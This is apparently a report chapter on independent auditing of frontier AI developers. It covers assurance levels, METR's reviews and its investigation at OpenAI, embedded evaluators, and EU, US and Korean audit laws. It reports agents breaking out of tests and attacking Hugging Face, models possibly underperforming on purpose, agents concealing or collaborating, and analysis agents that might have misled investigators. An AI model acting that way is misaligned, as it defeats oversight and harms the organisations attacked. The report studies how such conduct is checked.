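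The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large international group of experts, counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, also lists 12 companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's list includes no Chinese developers, although DeepSeek and Alibaba build highly capable models.

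In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies quantified the risk they would tolerate or said which capabilities would make them pause.

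The AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, covers six areas. Safety frameworks are only one of them, so a company's overall grade can't be read as a grade for its framework. Expert reviewers grade the companies from public documents and answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. The other five companies, including Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, got some form of D.

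Google DeepMind objected that the July 2025 edition covered only some of the company's safety work. The objection is fair to raise against any grade based largely on published material, and it applies even more to Stelling and colleagues, who scored the framework documents. A company can correct a score that is too low by publishing more, but graders need access to its internal records to tell when a score is too high.

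Both gradings also predate the 2026 revisions. Under Stelling and colleagues' criteria, Anthropic would probably now lose marks for dropping its commitment to pause and gain some for its regular risk reports.

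## How outside auditors check a developer

Outsiders can check whether a frontier developer follows its safety framework only if the company lets them test unreleased models, read internal records or question staff. In 2025 and 2026, several developers began to allow this, mostly on terms they strongly influenced.

### Evaluation, audit and investigation

Outside checks on a developer have different aims, though people often call them all audits. An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do, as when the hospital ran its triage assistant on 5,000 old records. An audit compares an organisation's conduct with written requirements, such as the hospital's rule that a senior doctor reviews the ratings every month. An investigation looks for the causes of something that went wrong, and the hospital would need one to learn why the patient with sepsis waited five hours.

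*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) combines model evaluations with compliance checks, because a model can do well in an evaluation even if its developer ignores its own rules, and those rules may be too weak even if the developer follows them. It defines frontier AI auditing as verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, with access to non-public information. Some of its authors have first-hand experience of this work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI models and might benefit from more demand for audits.

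One proposal is for auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can be misleading. An auditor who looks only at a released chatbot will miss a more capable model that only employees use. A favourable result can go out of date when engineers loosen a filter or connect the model to a new tool. Good protections on the public product don't stop thieves from copying the model's weights from a poorly guarded server.

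### What each kind of access allows

| Access | What an auditor can conclude | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | What ordinary users can get from the model with that day's safeguards | What the model could do without them, and what unreleased models can do |
| Model without safeguards | Roughly how dangerous the model would be if someone got round the safeguards | Whether the tests brought out its full ability |
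| Internals, such as weights and activations | Whether there are signs that the model is hiding an ability | How the company uses the model |
| Documents and logs | Whether the company ran the tests it described, and who approved the release | Whether the company left anything out |
| Staff | How people make decisions in practice | Whether employees feel free to talk |

Suppose an auditor gives a model 100 hacking tasks (the numbers here are invented). The model completes 3 through the public product, where safeguards block most of the others, and 60 without safeguards. The first result indicates what an ordinary user could do with the model, and the second indicates what a thief could do with a stolen copy. An auditor with only public access could not tell a weak model from a capable one with good safeguards. As with OpenAI's own tests, even 60 is only a lower bound, and the model might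 be underperforming on purpose.

Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, though a few had early or deeper access.

### Four levels of assurance

The same paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit supports. The costs are the paper's own estimates and are very uncertain.

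| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to internals, plus safety cases, logs and staff interviews | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
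| AAL-3, high | Several years; all models and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

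At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor might confirm that the developer's test results are reproducible and that the developer followed its release procedure. An audit must reach at least AAL-2 to show whether a developer keeps to its safety framework.

A January 2026 paper put the best current practice at AAL-1. It recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. According to the paper, AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment soon.

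### METR's reviews of risk reports

METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), has been cited as an example of AAL-1. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model might take on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, so METR could compare the version the public would read with the full text. METR agreed with Anthropic's risk assessment.

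In a review of this kind, METR tests the developer's argument instead of building its own case. METR could therefore also miss a danger that the developer never considered.

METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, again with access to an unredacted text. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March, and METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the second. The review found the evidence generally clear but identified places where more analysis would help.

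The next review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, was less favourable. It concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR had not shown that the risk was high, but it had published an unwelcome judgement about a company it relied on for access. METR (2026) also expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

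METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review non-public evidence. METR sent each company a private report. Each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the public report.

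METR (2026) reports that, in a separate project, one of its researchers worked inside Anthropic for weeks, with access to internal systems, to test the software that monitors the company's agents. Documents describing that software could not have shown how well it worked against someone trying to defeat it.

### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, covering:

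- the models involved
- their instructions
- the sequence of events
- the agents' reasoning
- any concealment
- any collaboration between agents
- whether the design of the test contributed

OpenAI requested the last question and chose the period under investigation. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the extent of the security breach, how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI's plans to fix the problem. The investigators could therefore describe what the agents had done, but not judge whether OpenAI had managed the risk properly.

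The auditors planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use either. They also had to request data instead of searching OpenAI's systems themselves.

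The extra visits greatly improved the evidence. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limitations, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196 from a broader search. To check how complete the records were, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. They concluded that their records covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, which they could not have claimed from the first 285 transcripts alone.

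Many transcripts were millions of words long, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. The agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that the agents had deliberately misled them. METR took no payment for the investigation but used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

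OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR said that OpenAI made no redactions important to the conclusions other than those noted in the report. METR also acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its substantive findings. This admission shows that needing access can influence even an unpaid reviewer.

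METR has proposed much broader investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would try to trace misbehaviour to specific training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes addressed the causes. METR expects this to take weeks or months.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a commitment to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported.

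Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted information.

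Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic is also planning an intermediate tier, in which evaluators would see more than SecureBio does and could publish without approval.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines the tasks described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* with the limits described in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

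| Assessor | Task | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI selects the staff it can speak to and may withhold some information |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
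| Transluce | Find gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests | Access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |

Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

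If an engineer tells Apollo that managers skipped a test, Apollo can't publish the statement unless there is other evidence for it or OpenAI attests to it. This protects OpenAI from mistaken remarks, but makes interviews less useful when the records are incomplete.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the four choices but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports the same criticism from AI researchers. The criticism seems fair, since OpenAI's own safety researchers presumably don't need a list of approved colleagues to ask a question. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so the terms may improve.

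METR's access at Anthropic could support an AAL-2 audit if METR spends months there and verifies the company's claims directly. METR is not allowed to see the model architecture, which appears to rule out AAL-3. The level of assurance will depend on what METR checks and reports.

### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

METR does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, although, according to its *Featured Research* page, companies have provided it with access and computing credits. Anthropic will pay Accenture, whose AI business Faculty is to evaluate Anthropic's models. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

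Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. A firm as large as Accenture may not depend on Anthropic, but a harsh report could still damage the two companies' joint business.

Even when evaluators refuse payment, Anthropic and OpenAI still choose them and can choose different ones next time. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could partly address this problem by using its power to request outside reviews, but it had not done so for the August 2026 risk report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026).

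Control over publication has been a major point of dispute. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors also include time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit but is harder to justify for a finding that the company broke its own rules.

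Auditors also need employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them believe they were dismissed for communicating with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whatever the reason, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews, which would help only if employees trust that what they say will stay private.

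### The comparison with financial auditing

Companies normally choose and pay their financial auditors too, so AI auditors are not disqualified because developers choose and pay them. But financial auditors work to detailed common standards, and in the United States the auditors of listed companies are inspected by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. No comparable body oversees the auditors of frontier AI developers.

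According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently in the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's access but not its authority, because METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank can't remove its examiners.

Financial auditing also offers a numerical test of independence, based on the share of a firm's annual fees that comes from one client. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields typically set the limit at 10% or 15%. If all clients pay the same, an auditor needs at least seven to keep each below 15%, and eleven to keep each below 10%. A specialist that audited only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would get 25% of its fees from each, so it would need other kinds of work, a looser limit or another source of money. At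 AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would require the money to come from someone other than the audited company.

Established auditing rules do not prevent every failure. The paper cites Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. It also describes an "expectations gap", in which the public thinks an audit guarantees that there was no fraud, although auditors promise much less. People could make the same mistake about an AI company with evaluators in its offices, so audit reports should state their level of assurance and what the auditors did not check.

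### Confidentiality, cost and immature criteria

Confidentiality is a stronger argument against publishing information, such as trade secrets, than against letting auditors see it. Anthropic cites confidentiality as a reason to use outside evaluators, who can examine evidence the company can't publish and share their conclusions. A company considering buying another may use a small "clean team" to examine the other's sensitive files. AI auditors can similarly work on the developer's computers under a non-disclosure agreement.

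A developer may still refuse to show auditors evidence that is relevant to the risk. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse inference when a developer refuses access without adequate justification, as they do under existing auditing standards. This would give the developer a reason to find a secure way to show the evidence.

The cost of an audit is modest for the largest developers. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year each. A $1 million audit would cost at most 0.5% of that yearly average. Smaller developers would find an audit harder to afford, and there may not be enough qualified auditors at any price.

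The objection that the criteria are immature is harder to answer. Brundage and colleagues concede that no set of criteria for auditing frontier AI is both universally accepted and sufficiently detailed. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results are very informative beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford University, said the evaluations are getting less accurate as AI systems become more complex.

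Contributors to the OECD's blog, giving their own views, describe an "AI evaluation gap". In *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, Tiedrich (2026) uses the term for the failure of current tests to predict real-world performance, either because scores are inflated or because test conditions differ from real ones. She expects better evaluations to increase trust and support wider use of AI. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé add on the same blog that policymakers have less information than the industry, so they must act on weak evidence or risk waiting until it is too late to prevent harm.

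Judging whether a model is safe requires better tests, but many of a developer's claims can be checked without them. Auditors can establish whether the company ran the tests it reported, left out unfavourable results, released the same model it had tested and got the approvals its framework requires.

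## Laws that require frameworks and audits

METR's staff work inside Anthropic because the company invited them. A law could require companies to allow such access, but most laws on AI risk management only require a company to have a framework, publish it or follow it. Few require an independent audit.

| Rule | Who it covers | What it demands | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea's AI Basic Act | Operators of "high-impact" AI, and developers of very large models | Have and follow | 22 January 2026, with no fines for at least a year | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
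| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of systems such as hiring or triage software | Have and follow; outside assessment of some systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Have and follow | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
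| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Have, publish and follow | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same developers | Have, publish and follow | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Largely the same developers | Have, publish, follow, and get an independent audit every year | 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
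| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers and agencies that use automated hiring tools | A yearly bias audit with a published summary, but no framework | July 2023 | $500, then $1,500 |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed it | Internal controls and an outside auditor | 29 September 2026 | None |

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every model before release, then skips a test. If the law only requires developers to have a framework, the developer has done nothing illegal. If the law also requires them to publish the framework, outsiders can read the promise. If it requires them to follow the framework, skipping the test is a violation, but the regulator still has to find out about it, and an audit is one way to do so.

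### Self-assessment and outside assessment in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout a system's life and have a quality management system. Before selling the system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements.

For most of the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage, providers assess their own compliance. They check their quality management and technical documentation against the Act, sign a declaration of conformity and add the CE marking. A hospital that buys a triage assistant with this marking therefore can't assume that an outsider has examined it.

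A notified body must assess biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover the requirements. AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure for the product, which often involves a notified body. If the triage assistant also counts as a medical device, a notified body may have to check it.

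Self-assessment is cheaper than assessment by a notified body and avoids a queue for the few that have AI expertise. Authorities can still demand the provider's file and impose a fine, but only if they decide to check. There is no evidence yet on how well this works, because the 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules, which were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for AI in regulated products.

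The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are already in force. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. It doesn't require a yearly independent audit of these developers, although the Code of Practice calls for outside evaluation in some cases. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself before release and restrict their access to the market.

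### The first EU enforcement steps

The Commission's AI Office first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it sent companies requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some of the requests asked developers about security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

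Blankvoort and colleagues had found only five such summaries in January, so the Commission was acting on a known gap. A company can be fined for an incorrect or misleading answer to an information request, and if its answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. But a request is a weaker check than an audit, because the company decides which documents answer it.

In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents broke out of tests and attacked other organisations. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. A court may have to settle the disagreement.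 If the lawyers are right, the Act would not cover some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its sources were anonymous, and a spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

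### California, New York and Korea

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, which was previously voluntary. They must also publish a report on each new model that summarizes their risk assessments and how far outside evaluators were involved. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks the rules in its framework, though the developer writes those rules itself.

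New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final amendments on 27 March 2026. The act requires frameworks and transparency reports that Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes as identical to California's. The state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so the duties may become more detailed. The penalties in the table come from AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*.

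Neither state requires an independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). California could have used an audit to check whether OpenAI halted development of GPT-6 Astra as the company's framework required. Without the training logs, the attorney general would struggle to enforce the legal duty to follow a framework.

Korea's AI Basic Act covers a wider range of organisations. Operators of high-impact AI, in fields such as health care, hiring and lending, must have a risk management plan, human oversight and records of their safety measures. Developers of very large models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the government. The Act encourages outside verification but doesn't require it. If a company neglects its risk management, the government would usually first order it to correct the problem,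 and can fine it for ignoring the order. The maximum fine is about $20,000, which is unlikely to deter a large developer.

### The Illinois audit duty

Illinois passed the first US law that requires large AI developers to get independent audits. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an audit start a year later. They apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning, and that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. A company that qualifies later has 90 days before its audit duty begins.

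The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, which requires the developer to:

- have a framework that covers ten topics, publish it and comply with it
- review the framework every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days
- publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model
- send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months
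- make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework

The Act's text limits the audit to this section, although Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as covering the Act's obligations in general. The rules on reporting serious incidents to the state and protecting whistleblowers are in other sections, so an auditor could issue a clean report on a developer that had failed to report an incident, unless the failure also violated the developer's own framework.

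The audit also covers only catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, certain unsupervised conduct by a model, or loss of control. Because the harm must come from a single incident, the definition excludes an assistant that harms hospital patients one at a time.

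**Who may do the audit.** The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but can't make the payment depend on the result. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have access to experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. It is unclear whether Anthropic's joint business group with Accenture would count as one. The Act doesn't limit the share of an auditor's income that can come from one client.

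The developer must give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of its published documents. The developer may ban copying and note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. The Act doesn't mention interviews with staff or tests of the model. If developers take "materials" to mean only documents, the audit may fall short of AAL-2, the level at which Brundage and colleagues expect an auditor to detect gaps between documents and practice.

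The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and set out the audit's methods. It must also name the people involved and disclose any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe and justify each redaction as far as confidentiality allows. The state also receives a redacted copy, although another part of the Act refers to unredacted reports in the state's possession.

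Suppose a developer's framework requires its safety officer to approve every release, but the auditor finds signed approvals for only four of the five models released that year. The auditor's report must describe the missing approval if it is material, but the auditor may still conclude that the developer "substantially complied". Readers therefore need the list of deviations as well as the conclusion. The attorney general could sue over the missing approval, because a developer violates the law by failing to comply with its own framework.

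The developer could also drop the approval rule. It would have to publish the change and a justification, but nobody has the power to reject the change. The next auditor would then apply the new text to later releases.

The penalties are weak. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so a developer might save money by skipping its first audit and paying the maximum penalty of $1 million. The penalty for skipping another could be up to $3 million. For a company with $500 million in revenue, these penalties are 0.2% and 0.6% of revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%. Bad publicity would probably deter a well-known developer more than the penalty would.

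### California's rules for auditors

California regulates AI auditors but does not require audits of frontier developers. Under AB 1405, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, the state will open a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may check the controls that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law.

The text of *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) sets stricter independence rules for auditors than the Illinois Act. Auditors may not assess their own work or negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. They also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead. Every report must state what the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in the evidence. The report goes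 to the client, but AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose their registration.

SB 813 covers "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. The state must develop the criteria for recognising them by 1 January 2028. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not require any company to hire one or undergo an audit. But the bill gives companies a reason to consider an audit, because one that followed a recognised standard is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm caused by AI.

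The Illinois audits are due to begin a year before California's register opens. Even after it opens, the register may not help Illinois, because AB 1405 seems to cover only audits of compliance with California law.

### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Donald Trump on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

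The accord took effect more than a year before the Illinois audit duty and may bring in auditors sooner. But it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company that dismissed its auditor would face criticism but no penalty. Signing the accord puts an audit at the "announced" level, one of the four levels of adoption.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can preempt, or override, state laws with federal law, but it has not done so for AI audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that the main attempts so far have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. The December 2025 order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states with "onerous" AI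 laws.

The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for AI developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. This could have ended the Illinois audit duty before the first audit. But according to BillTrack50's summary, the bill would also have licensed verification organisations assess whether the largest developers' frameworks adequately reduce catastrophic risks. That is a harder and more useful question than whether a developer followed its framework, which is the main question in Illinois.

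On 19 November one of the bill's sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, released an outline of a new version with "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but keep more protective ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may proceed without her Republican co-sponsor, and that the new version would add audits of AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

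Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but the president can still veto a bill. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a debate on 1 December, neither a Republican state lawmaker from Utah nor the head of the privacy group EPIC expected a comprehensive federal AI law within a year. If Illinois recognises a federal law with equivalent or stricter audits and incident reporting, developers can comply with that law instead of the state's requirements.

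### What an audit mandate produced in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using automated hiring or promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias in the past year. The law covers tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions. Employers must also post a summary of the audit results and tell candidates about the tool.

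The auditor compares the tool's selection or scoring rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, including combinations such as Hispanic women. As in the earlier example of the ranking software, the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.77 for women can publish the figure and keep using the tool, although it might still face a discrimination claim. The audit does not cover age, so it would have missed the ranking software's low rate for applicants over 50.

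In a 2024 study led by Lucas Wright of Cornell University, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 of the employers (4.6%) and 13 notices to candidates.

That figure can't be read as a compliance rate, because the law covers only employers whose tools play a large enough part in the decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. The city's rules exclude a tool if its score is one of several factors and does not outweigh the others or overrule a person's conclusion. Compliance would be 100% if only 18 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, but 10% if 180 did. An outsider can't tell whether a missing audit means that the employer broke the law or that the law did not apply, a problem the researchers called "null compliance".

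The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found that it relied mainly on complaints. The responsible department had received only two in about two years. This is weak evidence of compliance, because applicants may not know that a tool assessed them, and three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls about such tools to the city's hotline did not reach the right place. The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The auditors' cases were not proven violations, but the gap suggests that the department's checks were too superficial.

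Illinois has avoided part of this problem by using computing power and revenue to determine who needs an audit, which leaves less to a company's own judgement. Outsiders may still have to estimate the computing power. Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement from January 2027, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. From 2028, anyone can compare the list with the audit reports on the developers' websites. A developer that never files would be missing from the list, but there are few enough companies of this size for someone to notice the omission.

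### Arguments over mandatory audits

Supporters of mandatory audits argue that voluntary ones give the developer too much control. OpenAI could restrict which of its employees Apollo may interview, and a developer with something to hide can choose not to invite auditors at all. A legal duty sets minimum terms for every large developer, including those that don't want auditors. Supporters also compare AI audits with financial ones. According to Citizen Portal, the head of the Transparency Coalition said at a hearing on AB 1405 that businesses would not work without audited financial statements.

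Opponents reply that AI auditors lack the detailed standards that financial auditors have. The California Chamber of Commerce made this argument against AB 1405 at the same hearing, calling the bill premature. TechNet, a trade group, objected that the Illinois bill would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations", according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Keith reports a similar view from Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), who wants lawmakers to define what an audit would measure and suggests drawing on ISO's standards.

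This objection is weaker against the Illinois audit, which deals largely with factual questions, than against certifying that a model is safe. But the audit depends on how precise the developer's promises are, and a possible penalty gives developers a reason to keep them vague. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring every framework to name its tests, limits and responsible staff. Illinois requires frameworks to describe the developer's approach to ten topics but leaves most of these details open.

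Cost is a stronger objection to some mandates than to others. Schruers argues that inconsistent state rules are especially expensive for small businesses. The Illinois audit exempts developers with revenue of $500 million or less, while Local Law 144 can apply to a small employer. CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that this figure rests on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence of what a few audits a year would cost.

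The conflict of interest is harder to dismiss, because Illinois lets developers choose and pay their own auditors. Doug Fiefia, the Utah lawmaker at the December debate, said his state was considering how to prevent such conflicts without expanding government. A state could assign the auditors and recover the cost from developers. Illinois already charges large frontier developers a share of the cost of administering the Act, so it has a way to collect the money.

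## What developers report to the OECD

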